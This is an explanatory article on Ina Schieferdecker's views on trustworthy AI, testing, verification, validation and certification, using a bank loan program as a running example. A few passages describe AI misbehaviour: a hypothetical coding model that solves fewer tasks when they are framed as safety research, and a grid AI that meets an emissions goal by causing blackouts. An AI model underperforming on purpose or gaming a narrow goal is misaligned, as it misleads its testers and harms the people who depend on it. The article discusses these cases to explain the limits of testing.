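# Ina Schieferdecker on trustworthy AI, testing and certification

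## Who is Ina Schieferdecker, and what do testing and certification mean?

Ina Schieferdecker is a German computer scientist who has spent most of her career on software testing. She co-directed Fraunhofer FOKUS, a Berlin research institute for communication systems, and from 2019 to 2023 she ran the department of Germany's research ministry whose work included artificial intelligence. She is now an independent researcher and an honorary professor at the Technische Universität Berlin. Her statements on AI deal mostly with what makes it trustworthy, how engineers can check it and how Europe should regulate it. She has said little about certification, the formal confirmation that something meets stated requirements, and has not proposed a scheme of her own.

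### From telecoms testing to the research ministry

Schieferdecker joined FOKUS in October 1993, according to her *Curriculum vitæ of Ina K. Schieferdecker*. The institute then belonged to GMD, Germany's national research centre for information technology, and later became part of the Fraunhofer Society. Much of her early work was on telecommunications, where equipment from rival makers has to follow the same protocol. Testers usually check this by running a device through a fixed set of tests derived from the standard. Schieferdecker helped to write TTCN-3, a language for expressing such tests, and worked on it at the European standards body ETSI until 2014. The standard defines in advance what a correct response looks like, which makes testing easier, but AI systems often have no such definition.

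Informatik Aktuell's profile *Prof. Dr. Ina Schieferdecker*, from her years as director, lists "testing and certification" among her research interests. From 2003 to 2020 she was a member of the German Testing Board, the German arm of the international body behind the Certified Tester exams. She was also president of ASQF, an association for software quality, from 2015 to 2019.

She co-led FOKUS from January 2015 to the end of September 2019. Her CV lists her as "Co-Director", and she says she "co-led" the institute in Schieferdecker and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Ina Schieferdecker*, an interview with Barbara Steffen of METAFrame Technologies. The German computing society's profile of her, Gesellschaft für Informatik's *Prof. Dr. Ina Schieferdecker*, gives the same dates but describes her as the institute's sole head. From January 2016 she also held a chair at TU Berlin for the quality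 engineering of open distributed systems, whose parts run on many connected machines.

Schieferdecker encountered AI as a student at Humboldt University in the form of logic programming, which she found too narrow. She told Steffen that her colleagues at FOKUS used AI for autonomous driving and to analyse medical data, optimise software tests and lay out telecom networks, always "on the application side, not the development side". That probably explains why, in her later statements, she tends to ask what a service does for its users before she asks what technology is inside it.

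Two further posts extended her work from engineering to society. In September 2017 she became a founding director of the Weizenbaum Institute, which studies what digitalisation does to society. She led two research groups there, one of them on how critical AI-based systems are, including questions about bias, trustworthiness, resource use and working conditions. She also sat on the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), which advises the federal government, and worked on its 2019 report on the digital age. The dates differ slightly, as she told Steffen that she was a member from 2015 to 2019, while her CV lists her work on the report from October 2016. The council discussed AI as humanity's most powerful tool, as a companion to every person, and as humanity's master, though she does not share the last view.

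From October 2019 to June 2023, she was a director-general, a senior civil servant, at the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF). Her department covered quantum technologies, materials, microelectronics, communications, software, AI and the future of work, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Prof. Dr. Ina Schieferdecker*. It supported the EU AI Act and ran the federal AI research programmes. She then returned to research without the backing of an institute.

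### A loan program as an example

Suppose a bank buys a program that approves some loan applications at once and passes the rest to a clerk. The bank has written down a single rule, which is that a clerk has to look at the application if the applicant's monthly repayments on all loans would be more than 35 percent of net monthly income.

A test case is a chosen input together with the result the program should give. If an applicant earns €3,000 a month, 35 percent of that is €1,050. With repayments of exactly €1,050, the expected result is approval. With €1,051, it is referral to the clerk. Testers like such boundaries because programmers make mistakes there. If a programmer typed "at least 35 percent" where the bank wrote "more than 35 percent", the program would sort nearly every applicant correctly but fail the first of these two tests. Testers call the source of the expected result the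 test oracle. Here it is the bank's written rule. If the bank replaced the rule with a model trained on ten years of past loans, a tester would have no rule to look up, and finding an oracle would become a separate problem.

Running these tests is part of verification, which means checking that a system is technically sound and meets its specification. Verification can also involve reading the code or proving things about it mathematically. Validation means checking that the system meets its users' real needs in its intended use. The loan program can pass verification and still fail validation. If the bank defined income as last month's income, an application from a translator whose clients pay twice a year would go to the clerk in ten months out of twelve, whatever she earns over the year. More verification would not help, because the program already meets its specification and the fault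 is in the specification. Someone has to watch the program being used by actual applicants and clerks.

Validation also holds only for a specific use. If the bank starts using the same program to sort business loans, it has to validate it again for that purpose.

Quality assurance is the wider term for everything people do to make a system fit for its purpose and to show that it is. For the loan program, that would include reviewing the income rule before anyone writes code, testing the software, trying it out with a few clerks, and looking at complaints after the launch. If the bank had discussed the rule with its clerks first, the translator's problem might have come up before there was any software to test.

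How much of this effort is reasonable depends on criticality, the harm that a failure or misuse could do in a given application. When the loan program is used as described, a mistake often means that the applicant waits a day for the clerk. If the bank let the same code refuse people outright, a mistake could make someone lose a home. Criticality therefore depends on how the software is used. Schieferdecker made the same point about education in the Schieferdecker and Steffen interview, where she distinguished AI that supports one student's learning from AI that assesses a whole group of students or an entire university. The kind of harm also varies. Unfair treatment is a crucial risk when AI helps to judge creditworthiness, but hardly matters when AI predicts which machine needs maintenance, according to the Lamarr Institute's *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be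 guaranteed?*

According to Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts, who decides how critical an application is depends on whether certification is compulsory. The state has to make the assessment where it wants mandatory approval or certification, but companies that seek certification voluntarily can make it themselves. This is the network's view and not necessarily Schieferdecker's.

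### Why a passed test is not a certificate

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or person meets stated requirements, which usually come from a standard. According to *Vertrauenswürdige KI durch Standards?*, from the think tank interface, standardisation specifies what a product must do, and certification can then confirm that it does. Certificates are useful mainly to people who cannot judge for themselves. *Whitepaper Zertifizierung* (2023), a German paper on AI certificates for consumers, gives the examples of baby food and lifts, whose safety hardly any customer could examine. According to the paper, a certificate can be based either on the product meeting requirements that someone can check, or on its maker having developed it in a structured process with effective quality assurance and risk control.

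In the loan example, a product certificate would mean that an outside body had examined a particular version of the program against a list of requirements, perhaps on data security. For a process certificate, the certifier would check whether the company that makes the program reviews every change, records its tests and follows up on errors. These habits make good software more likely, but the certifier may not have looked at the loan program itself. A personal certificate would go to one of the company's testers who had passed an exam on test methods. It would be evidence that she knows how to find a boundary error, but not that she had time to look for one in this program.

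A test result establishes much less than any of these. It records that one version gave certain answers to certain inputs on a certain day. Anyone can produce one, including the maker, and it carries no official authority. So the loan program could pass every test its maker has and still have no certificate, because no outside body has examined it.

A program can also be certified and still have serious problems. It might hold a certificate for data security but treat freelancers badly, because fairness to freelancers was not a requirement. The maker might hold a process certificate and still ship the version with the "at least" error. Or the bank might install an update a week after the certifier has finished, so that the certificate applies to a version the bank no longer runs. Certifiers normally want to see test results, so testing is part of the evidence for certification. But a certificate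 doesn't prove that software has no serious errors, so it helps to ask what it covers, which version it applies to, and who issued it.

Schieferdecker herself uses these terms in roughly this order. She told Steffen that the impact of an application "needs to be verified, validated, and possibly certified", which is the interview's only mention of certification.

### What there is to go on

The evidence for her views is uneven, and some of it needs careful handling.

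The earliest pieces date from 2019. In March of that year she spoke at a Berlin conference on the dependability of software. Her German slides from it are terse because she had only ten minutes to introduce the day, according to the programme, Münchner Kreis' *Software-Verlässlichkeit* (2019). The organisers assigned certification and liability to a speaker from the industry association BITKOM, and planned a separate talk on software certificates and test seals by an official of the Federal Office for Information Security. If her slides cover those subjects only briefly, that may reflect the division of labour more than any lack of interest. A second set of German slides, from 2025, is just as compressed. The bullet points in both sets show which subjects she thought worth raising, but seldom what she would have argued about them.

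Abbany (2019) states at the top of *What is a European artificial intelligence?*, a December 2019 interview with Schieferdecker for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, that the ministry had to approve the text before publication, and that it redacted and altered it. The printed answers do not entirely match the recording of 5 December. Schieferdecker had been in office for about two months and spoke as an official. For example, she declined to discuss military uses, whereas in the later interview with Steffen she called for an international discussion of red lines for autonomous weapons. It is safest to treat the Deutsche Welle text as a position that both she and the ministry were willing to publish. Where she says much the same after leaving office, it is reasonable to take the view as her own.

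The fullest English source is an interview with Barbara Steffen, which Schieferdecker gave as a private researcher. It appeared in 2025 in a volume of thirty dialogues, two of them with chatbots. According to the *Preface* (Steffen, Lee and Steffen, 2025), Steffen held 23 interviews face to face at AISoLA, a conference on AI, and five more online afterwards. She opens *Let's Talk AI with Edward A. Lee* (Lee and Steffen, 2025) by placing the conversation at the conference, but does not do so in the interview with Schieferdecker, which may therefore have been one of the later five. The exact date is not available. Schieferdecker speaks of her ministry work as over, which puts the conversation after June 2023. The reference list includes a preprint from May 2024, so she or the editors were still working on the text in that month or later. Her comments on the EU AI Act may well predate the law's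 entry into force in August 2024.

The exact wording also needs to be read with some caution. Software transcribed the recordings and produced a raw and an AI-enhanced version of each, which the interviewees could choose between, merge and edit. Schieferdecker mentions in the interview that she uses AI to improve her written English. She approved the text, so it counts for more than an off-the-cuff remark, but it would be unwise to rely much on the choice of a single word.

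German interviews and podcasts where she discusses testing or certifying AI are scarce, but her longer German writing helps fill the gaps. *Vertrauen in KI-basierte Systeme schaffen* ("Creating trust in AI-based systems") is a chapter in *(Un)ergründlich*, a 2019 volume edited by Karoline Krenn, Simon Hunt and Peter Parycek. The chapter's bibliography ranges from the Ariane 5 rocket's software failure to 2017 and 2018 papers on automated testing of neural networks, so she was following research on how to test AI well before the current generation of chatbots. Her most recent text is a chapter from September 2026. The file has an English version followed by the German original.

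Since leaving the ministry, Schieferdecker has mostly researched testing with AI, which means using AI to test any kind of software, for instance by having a language model write the test cases. Testing of AI means checking an AI system itself, such as the loan program once the bank has trained it on past loans. She described her current interest to Steffen as testing "primarily not of AI, but with AI", and her publication list in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Ina Schieferdecker*, supports this. Her papers there from 2024 and 2025 include a taxonomy of AI for software testing, a survey of the literature on the same subject and a paper on AI-assisted software engineering. One paper from 2024 is about AI systems themselves, specifically whether they are sustainable.

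## What makes an AI system trustworthy, in her account?

In her Berlin talk of 13 March 2019, Schieferdecker presented two lists of criteria side by side. Her umbrella term was *Verlässlichkeit* (dependability), by which she meant that software reliably does what it should.

The first list contains qualities familiar to any software engineer: functionality, performance, IT security, data protection, robustness and longevity. For the loan program, functionality means that it applies the 35 percent rule, and performance means that it does so fast enough on a busy day. Robustness means that it copes when an applicant leaves the income field blank. IT security keeps intruders out, while data protection also limits what the bank itself may do with people's details. Longevity means that someone can still maintain the program in fifteen years, when its programmers have left.

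The second list contains responsibility, impact, labelling, traceability and controllability. Responsibility means that someone has to answer for the program's decisions, and impact means that someone has to examine how it affects applicants. Labelling means telling applicants that software handled their case. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct how a system was built or how it reached a result, and controllability means that the bank's staff can step in. The slides contain little explanation, so these interpretations draw on the Algo.Rules, a German rule set that has a counterpart to each of the five criteria and that Schieferdecker (2020) quoted in full in *Responsible Software Engineering*.

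The second list goes beyond classical software quality because testers can't assess it just by running the program. If two banks installed identical copies, but one named a manager to answer for wrong decisions and the other sent complaints to a hotline, the copies would score the same on the first list and differently on the second. Traceability and controllability depend partly on the code, since a developer has to build in the log and the off switch, but somebody at the bank still needs the authority to use them.

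### Responsible software engineering

Schieferdecker opens the 2020 chapter by claiming that software trustworthiness "today is more about acceptance than technical quality". She argues that software now supports or makes decisions in settings such as elections and online trading, and that customers often buy access to a service where they used to buy a product. They will accept such a service only if they trust it. She adds that most people worldwide reject AI in schools, courts and armies because they fear misuse of data or a loss of self-determination, but she cites no survey for this.

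She then describes a software-based system as a chain. Sensors produce data, and algorithms compute with the data or learn from them. The result is what she calls automatisms, tasks that the system carries out by itself, and actuators turn its decisions into changes in the physical world. The qualities that matter for algorithms, she says, are computability, correctness and data quality, while those for automatisms are traceability, fairness and "decision sovereignty", meaning that people keep the final say.

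The loan program fits this model if the terms are stretched a little. The online form is the sensor, the comparison with 35 percent is the algorithm, and approving a loan without a clerk is the automatism. The transfer of the money is the nearest thing to an actuator. When the program keeps sending the translator with irregular income to the clerk, the algorithm is computing correctly. The translator's problem arises at the next step, the automatism, which is where Schieferdecker places fairness.

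She also counts the data that train or steer a program as part of the software. If the bank replaces its written rule with a model trained on ten years of past loans, someone has to check those loan files as well as the code.

The rest of her argument is about who has to act. She names five elements of responsible software engineering:

- **Sustainability by design** is a task for "people in power", who should examine which values a system builds in and how much energy and other resources it uses.
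- **Techno-social responsibility** falls to the software community, which should work out how digital business models may and may not affect society, and shape them accordingly.
- **Responsible technology development** is up to society, which should fund research that serves agreed goals, including the UN's sustainable development goals.
- **State-of-the-art software engineering** belongs in every project, with methods that suit the software's purpose and its criticality.
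- **A Weizenbaumian Oath** would commit everyone in the profession to general principles. She named it after Joseph Weizenbaum (1923–2008), a computing pioneer who became a critic of how people use computers.

A test team could deliver only one of these elements by itself, state-of-the-art engineering. The others come with no measure of success, so nobody could use them to decide whether the loan program is trustworthy enough to buy. They are better read as an agenda for the profession.

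Schieferdecker wanted the oath's principles taught in professional training, including the Certified Tester courses, but she did not spell out its wording. Andrea Knaut and Stefan Ullrich, a colleague she thanks in her chapter, took up the idea in their 2022 introduction to a reprint of Weizenbaum's *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). They welcomed the oath but warned that design steps and test criteria can't cover everything it requires. In their view, whoever swears it must also be ready to reject some software from the start, and to ask "do we really need this?" before asking how to make it safe.

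Her five elements hardly allow for that kind of refusal. In the Schieferdecker and Steffen interview, she instead said one might even call it forbidden not to use AI "wherever its use is appropriate". How far this goes depends largely on who decides what is appropriate. She clearly thinks some uses might not be, since she wants red lines for autonomous weapons.

Some of this thinking came out of her research group on critical AI systems. According to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Criticality of AI-based Systems*, the group worked from 2017 to 2022 and combined metrics from quality engineering with questionnaires, interviews and public debates. The group's description and the 2020 chapter contain almost the same sentence about needing new strategies that ensure more than safety, efficiency, reliability and security. Schieferdecker told Steffen that she led the group, but the institute names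 only Bettina Berendt and Diana Serbanescu as its heads, probably because the list dates from after her move to the ministry in 2019.

### Trust and trustworthiness

In the interview, Schieferdecker and Steffen discuss trust and trustworthiness separately, while the 2020 claim treats them as one. People's trust rests largely on experience and involves relying on others, being vulnerable to them and expecting them to be honest. Trustworthiness is a property of the system or its provider. It includes quality, security, performance, reliability and robustness, and gives trust a technical basis.

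By these definitions, the 2020 claim is wrong as she worded it, because whether people like a program doesn't determine whether it is trustworthy. A popular program can be full of security holes, for example. What she called trustworthiness in 2020 is closer to what she now calls trust.

She doesn't seem to see this as a change of mind, since she cites the 2020 chapter when she tells Steffen that high-quality systems that fit their purpose can provide a technical basis for trust. The two accounts are consistent if the older sentence is about whether software succeeds, which requires both that it be good and that people accept it. She makes a similar point in the interview, warning that technical means alone won't secure AI systems and that rules, processes and staff have to deal with misuse and malfunction. In 2020 she also wanted to extend software quality to cover transparency and fairness,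 but neither is among the properties of trustworthy systems that she lists for Steffen. Her lists there end in "etc.", so the omission doesn't show that she had dropped them.

The later wording is more useful because it allows for mistaken trust. Steffen asked whether people trust AI too much or too little. Schieferdecker replied that people can trust without any knowledge, and she attributed much of the existing mistrust to the novelty of AI and the small number of companies that control it. Neither is a software defect, so if she is right, a company could make its model more robust and secure without reducing people's mistrust.

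### Who has to understand the system?

Schieferdecker's remarks on transparency look inconsistent at first. She wrote in 2020 that transparency, traceability and explainability become "the central quality criteria" as software spreads through society. Yet in December 2019, probably within months of finishing that text, she told Abbany that she often heard people on panels demand transparent algorithms, but that she saw things differently. She said that not everyone has to understand AI, or can, and that most people have learned to trust planes and giant tankers without understanding how planes work or tankers float. Then, in the Schieferdecker and Steffen interview, she predicted that explainability would matter less as AI systems improve and become part of everyday life, except in applications where a human user makes the final decision.

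Most of the conflict goes away because different people need to understand different things. In 2020 Schieferdecker used "transparency" to mean that users get a solid understanding of what a piece of software does and doesn't provide. A passenger can know where a plane is going without knowing how the engine works. She also wanted goals, features and responsibilities to be traceable, which largely requires good records. Straight after the aircraft comparison, she told Abbany that there must be tools to understand unexpected decisions and, if necessary, to counter them where they affect people or organisations. So engineers and examiners need access to the inner workings, a person whose loan application fails needs reasons she can dispute, and everyone else needs good grounds to believe that someone competent has examined the system.

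*Nachvollziehbare KI* (Samek and Schmid, 2025), a German white paper on traceable AI, sorts explanations in much the same way, by audience, subject and purpose. A recent policy brief by Schieferdecker and eleven co-authors, *KI-basiertes Software-Engineering als Schlüsseltechnologie digitaler Souveränität* (Becker, Bodden and colleagues, 2026), is broadly consistent with this. It argues that trust in AI-generated software stays fragile unless someone can check the software. It calls for minimum standards for traceability and reproducibility and for final approval by qualified people, but doesn't ask that the public understand the code.

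The aircraft comparison has a weakness, however. An Airbus A340-600 has more than four million parts, and its makers test each one separately against set requirements, according to the introduction to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Explainable AI*, an interview with Wojciech Samek, who leads AI research at another Fraunhofer institute in Berlin. Nobody writes a requirement for a single parameter of a neural network, because training sets the values. Medicines might serve her argument better, since doctors prescribe some whose mechanism no one fully understands and rely on trials to show that they work. Samek makes that comparison himself but replies that the problems start with the evaluation. One image classifier scored well at recognising pictures of horses, but researchers later found that it was responding to a copyright watermark on many of them, which the score had not revealed.

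Explanation methods exposed such tricks. One of them, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes a model's output backwards through the network, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution, until the shares reach the image's pixels. If most of the output is traced to the watermark, the model has learned the wrong thing. A loan model could go wrong in the same way. Suppose one branch served mostly wealthy customers and printed its own code on their forms. A model trained on the old files might learn to approve applications with that code, and it would do well on every test drawn from those files.

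This objection does little to weaken her claim that the public needn't understand AI, because the people who have to find the watermark are experts. It does more to weaken her prediction that explainability will become less of a concern as quality improves, because without looking inside a model it can be hard to tell whether its quality has improved or only its score. Samek, by contrast, expects explainability to become more important as models grow more complex. Schieferdecker was talking mainly about what will make people accept AI, and she may well be right about that. But by her own distinction between trust and trustworthiness, if the public stops asking for explanations, that shows only that people trust AI more, not that AI has become more trustworthy.

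Her exception for human decision-makers has a different problem, because explanations often don't help them catch mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Participants who saw explanations followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Their decisions improved overall, but mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

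In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0 percent of a set of hard questions right on their own and 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer. With an explanation added, they scored 48.8 percent but felt more confident. They had learned beforehand that the AI was right about 76 percent of the time, which means many were still rejecting good advice.

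A member of the Weizenbaum Institute's criticality group had found something similar earlier. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) built known biases into an image model and asked 240 people to find them. Participants who compared various images with the model's predictions did better than those who got explanations based on visual concepts. Participants who got counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to decide differently, did about as well as those who compared images, and identified some biases more accurately.

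According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), explanations can still improve people's judgement when they show where the model's reasoning differs from the person's own, but explanations that are merely fluent can create an illusion of understanding. Mishra and colleagues also cite work suggesting that appropriate reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim for themselves. The bank's clerk could do this by seeing the applicant's account statements next to the recommendation, which would probably help more than a well-written paragraph on why the model recommended approval. These studies measured whether people rely on advice sensibly. They did not test whether an explanation helps a rejected applicant to contest a decision, which is the use Schieferdecker stressed in 2019.

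### Bias, open models and training data

Schieferdecker does not think all bias is bad. In the Schieferdecker and Steffen interview, she says that people need it to tell friends from strangers, and that a learning program also uses it when adapting to a student. She objects to bias that nobody intended or that goes against "our ethical values", and she accepts that fairness is always relative to such values.

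As a remedy she proposes to "liberalise" AI, by which she means making models open source and disclosing their training data. She only outlines the argument, which can be filled in as follows. A model can only draw on the distributions in its data, so outsiders who can see the data can find out who is missing or badly represented. If small companies, public bodies and researchers can build on open models, people will also have more models to choose from, and one company's oversights will matter less. When Steffen asked about Meta's release of its language models, Schieferdecker called such openness a step forward and said she did not consider it risky. Openness also fits her wider wish for public control of AI. She would still let companies build proprietary versions on top of the common models.

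A company can publish a model for anyone to download without disclosing its training data, though, and the data matter more for her argument. Disclosure can also conflict with data protection, which was on her own list in 2019. The bank could hardly publish ten years of its customers' loan files, but it could let an examiner see them under a duty of confidentiality, or publish how many freelancers they include and how often clerks turned down freelancers' applications.

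Those figures would show a gap between freelancers and employees, but not whether the gap is a bias. Freelancers may have defaulted more often, or clerks may have distrusted them without good reason. Even if freelancers did default more often, the bank has to decide whether to judge a careful translator by the record of other freelancers. Schieferdecker claims only that openness "can help" against bias, which seems about right. Her statement that open models carry no risk is harder to accept, because she doesn't discuss people who might download one to misuse it, and a developer can't recall a model once others have copied it.

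## How far can software testing establish that AI works as it should?

Much of an AI system is ordinary software, which testers can check as they always have. If the bank replaces its written rule with a trained model, the program still has an online form, a database and a step that passes some applications to a clerk. A tester can leave the income field blank or cut the connection to the database, and check the result against a written requirement. In *Navigating the growing field of research on AI for software testing*, Schieferdecker (2025) describes a test case as a set of preconditions, inputs and expected outputs. That description can also apply to AI, but with a trained model it is difficult to know what output to expect.

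Her use of the basic terms varies a little. In that paper, from June 2025, validation covers whether software meets its requirements. On the slides of the same title that Schieferdecker (2025) showed in Aarhus two months later, verification covers this, and validation means checking fitness for purpose. The slides match common usage better. In both versions, she expects testing to contribute to both verification and validation.

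### A model without an answer key

The trained model may approve or refer an applicant with repayments of exactly 35 percent, depending on dozens of other details, and no document states which decision is right. Testers call this the oracle problem. It is older than today's chatbots. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey cited in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), appeared in 2015.

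The bank could use repayment as its oracle only for people who got a loan, by checking whether those the model would approve paid it back. If a clerk turned someone down in 2019 and the model would now approve them, the files contain no repayment record to compare with the model's decision.

Testers have partial substitutes for knowing the right answer. One is metamorphic testing, which Schieferdecker lists in the Aarhus slides among methods that have been around for a long time. The tester only needs to know how two answers should relate. If the model approves a translator on €3,000 a month, it should also approve her on €3,500 with everything else unchanged. A model that breaks this rule has a fault, but a bad model can still pass the test, for example by refusing everybody. Testers can also run the new version next to the old one and look at the differences, which reveals changes but not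 which version was right.

Test results can also vary. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Because one correct answer is weak evidence, the tester has to repeat the question and report how often the answer was right. A simpler model for assessing loans may give the same answer every time, but its behaviour can change throughout when the bank retrains it on newer files.

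The third difference is that nobody wrote the model's behaviour down in code. In the old program, a tester knew that mistakes collect around 35 percent and tested there. The trained model has boundaries too, but they come from the training data and may lie somewhere unexpected, such as between two postcodes. Testers of ordinary software often measure how many lines of code their tests have run. That figure is almost useless for a neural network, because nearly the same lines run for every applicant, only with different numbers. There is also usually no line to correct when the tester finds a fault, so the bank has to change the data or the training and then test again.

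### What 300 clean tests establish

Without a known boundary to aim at, a tester can still sample. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from Schieferdecker.

Suppose the bank draws 300 applications at random from those it normally receives, experienced clerks agree on the right result for each, and the model gets all 300 right. If the model fails on a share *p* of applications, the chance of 300 passes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9 percent for *p* = 1 percent and less for any higher *p*. The bank can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, when every test passes, this upper limit is three divided by the number of tests, so showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

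Whether one percent is good enough depends on the program's criticality. At 50,000 applications a year it allows for up to 500 wrong decisions.

The limit also holds only for the conditions the bank sampled. If 15 of the 300 applicants were freelancers, the same formula gives a limit of about 18 percent for freelancers alone, so the test would give the translator little protection. If the bank finds a failure and retrains the model until it passes, it needs new cases for the next test, because the model now fits the original 300.

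Getting a representative sample is harder for AI that works on long, open-ended tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who used such a model internally that year saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

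The wording of a task could also affect test results. Suppose a coding model solved fewer tasks when the prompt described them as safety research than when it described the same tasks as ordinary product work. A tester who used only the product wording would overestimate how well the model does safety work.

For some systems, it isn't clear what a representative sample would be. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) compares AI agents with a laboratory analyser, which a lab validates once against reference standards and then trusts in daily use. That works because the task stays the same and the validation data represent it. An agent that works on research questions gets a different task each time, and the paper calls the validation of such systems an open question. The policy brief by Becker and colleagues, including Schieferdecker, also lists how best to design and validate software with AI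 at its core as an open research question. So she does not claim that existing test methods are enough for AI.

### Cutting emissions by switching off the power

Sampling can at best show that a system does what somebody asked for, which can itself be the problem. Schieferdecker gave Steffen the example of an AI that helps run an electricity network with a lot of renewable energy and is supposed to reduce CO2 emissions. She said a "seemingly logical solution" might be to switch off energy production, but the resulting blackouts could be catastrophic.

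Suppose the engineers had written the requirement as "reduce emissions by at least 30 percent". The AI reduces them by far more, so it passes verification, and would pass 300 tests out of 300. It fails validation because the people on the network need electricity, a known need that the engineers left out of the requirement. The example works only with this narrow wording. In her version, the AI is also meant to make the network more stable, and if the engineers had included stability in the specification, an ordinary test would have caught the blackout.

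They can add a rule that supply must always meet demand. But the AI might then meet both requirements by running down the reserve that the network needs when a power station fails. Each new rule lets testers check for a known mistake, but somebody has to think of the mistake or see it happen first.

Her remedy is to involve experts. She told Steffen that they must take part in decisions whenever people use automation, with or without AI, and that a human should remain in charge of key decisions. She said it is still "necessary to determine" how experts can check AI systems' suggestions and correct them where needed.

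How well this works depends on how much time the expert has. If the AI proposes tomorrow's schedule for the power stations, an engineer can see that it would supply no electricity and reject it. But if the AI adjusts the network within seconds, the power would be out before the engineer could review the change, so the engineer has to act beforehand, for instance by setting a minimum supply that a separate control enforces whatever the AI proposes.

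The expert also has to check carefully, and the studies of AI advice in the previous section showed that people often follow wrong recommendations. Programmers seem to do this too. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) draws on a roundtable whose participants observed that developers increasingly accept AI-generated code with little scrutiny, and it concludes that manual review is an unreliable safeguard. Experts are probably more useful in Schieferdecker's example than in routine review, because an empty power schedule is easy to notice.

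### Testing with AI

Most of Schieferdecker's own recent research uses AI as the tester. To organise the growing literature on this, she built ai4st, a taxonomy that classifies each paper by

- **purpose**, which is to understand, generate or improve something in testing;
- **target**, the testing activity or technique that the AI supports;
- **AI type**, from symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules, to generative and agentic AI; and
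- **automation level**, from no AI support to full automation.

A paper on a language model that proposes tests for a programmer to choose from would fall under generative AI, test case generation and a middle level of automation. The taxonomy is also a machine-readable file, so a researcher can query it, for example for all papers on agentic AI in testing.

She tried it out on a literature survey. She started with papers from ICSE 2025, a large software engineering conference, and its workshops, then followed their references and added papers from two digital libraries, for a total of 1,643. Of these, 949 used at least two software testing terms, and 656 of those also used AI terms. After she had read the candidates and applied her exclusion criteria, 38 remained.

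One of those criteria excluded research on the testing of AI. The survey therefore can't show how well anyone can test a loan model, and its narrowing from 1,643 papers to 38 doesn't mean the field is small. She also left out benchmarks and comparisons because her aim was to see whether the taxonomy could classify the papers, and it could. According to the paper, the 38 cover every level of automation, but according to the Aarhus slides, they cover every level except full automation. *Artificial Intelligence in Software Testing and Beyond* (Lisaru and Kifor, 2026) reviews both the use of AI to test software and the assurance of AI systems, and keeps the two separate, as she does.

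Two of the 38 papers bear directly on the oracle problem because they use neural networks or language models to supply the expected result. This helps only if the model's results are more reliable than the program's. On slides for two talks, Schieferdecker showed chatbots' answers to the question of whether AI can test itself. ChatGPT 4's answer, in Schieferdecker (2024), *The potential of AI in next-generation test automation*, was that it was possible in theory but people would probably remain necessary. ChatGPT 5's answer, nine months later, was that AI can check consistency but struggles to determine whether an output meets the user's intent. Schieferdecker's own conclusion in Aarhus was that AI-based methods and tools still "need to be improved significantly".

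For *Mit KI zu besseren Testergebnissen* ("Better test results with AI"), which she presented in Hamburg on 4 July 2025, Schieferdecker (2025) had three AI tools write unit tests for a simple address book that stores, finds and deletes entries and saves them to a file. A unit test checks one small part of a program. All three tools produced plausible lists of tests, but each list had gaps. For example, only CoPilot's included a full address book, and only Qodo Gen's included a corrupted file. None of the test code was ready to use.

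| Tool | Corrections the generated tests needed |
| --- | --- |
| UnitTestAI | Missing package and imports, wrong constructors and data types, wrong methods, unhandled exceptions |
| Qodo Gen | Missing package and imports, wrong return types, wrong methods, unhandled exceptions |
| CoPilot | Missing package and imports |

Her list comes from one small program and the tools of mid-2025. Coding agents can now write, run and repair tests by themselves, as Becker and colleagues describe, so people should rarely see a missing import any more. Most of the errors on her list are easy to notice because they stop a test from compiling or running. The list contains no test that runs but expects the wrong result, which would be a worse error.

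She advised her audience to give the tool the source code as context, check the generated tests, and use further prompts to improve them. Giving the tool the source code carries a risk. If the loan program contains the "at least 35 percent" error, a tool that writes tests from that code may well produce one whose expected result is that an applicant with repayments of €1,050 goes to the clerk. The program sends the applicant there, so the test passes despite the error.

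### When agents write the code and the tests

In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) considers how testing changes when agents do much of the development. In classical engineering, people mostly test code after it is written, to judge whether it is ready. In agentic software engineering, tests become "continuous sources of evidence and feedback" that the agent uses to decide what to do next. An agent might code the bank's rule as "at least", see the test at €1,050 fail, change the code to "more than" and rerun all the tests. Nobody at the bank would see the first version. People would set the goals, limits and quality requirements and take responsibility for the result.

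The chapter also distinguishes how software is created from how it runs, which helps show where the oracle problem arises. If an agent writes the loan program but the finished program applies the 35 percent rule, she would call it "agentically created classical software". Testers can check it against the written rule just as they would if a person had written the program. They lack an oracle when an AI model makes the decisions while the program is running, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

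The first practical difficulty is that agents may produce software faster than anyone can check it. Schieferdecker warns that verification and validation could become the bottleneck. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), which she cites, makes the same argument. She also cites Liu and colleagues (2026), who traced 484,606 problems to 304,362 AI-generated changes in public code. Most were "code smells", signs of poor design that need not be errors, but about a quarter of all the problems were still there in the latest version. According to *Assistance to Autonomy* (2026), a review of 92 studies, industry uses agents most in phases such as testing and maintenance, where running the software shows whether the result is any good. This is encouraging for testing, provided the tests check the right thing.

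When one agent writes both the code and the tests, it can make the same mistake in both. If it misreads "more than" as "at least" each time, the tests won't catch the error. *Research with AI Agents* describes a milder case, a system called SPARK that writes code to analyse tissue images. The system ran each piece of code on ten sample image tiles. If the code failed, a second agent received the error message and could revise the code up to three times. The check covered whether the code ran and how long it took, so code that ran quickly but measured the wrong thing would have passed.

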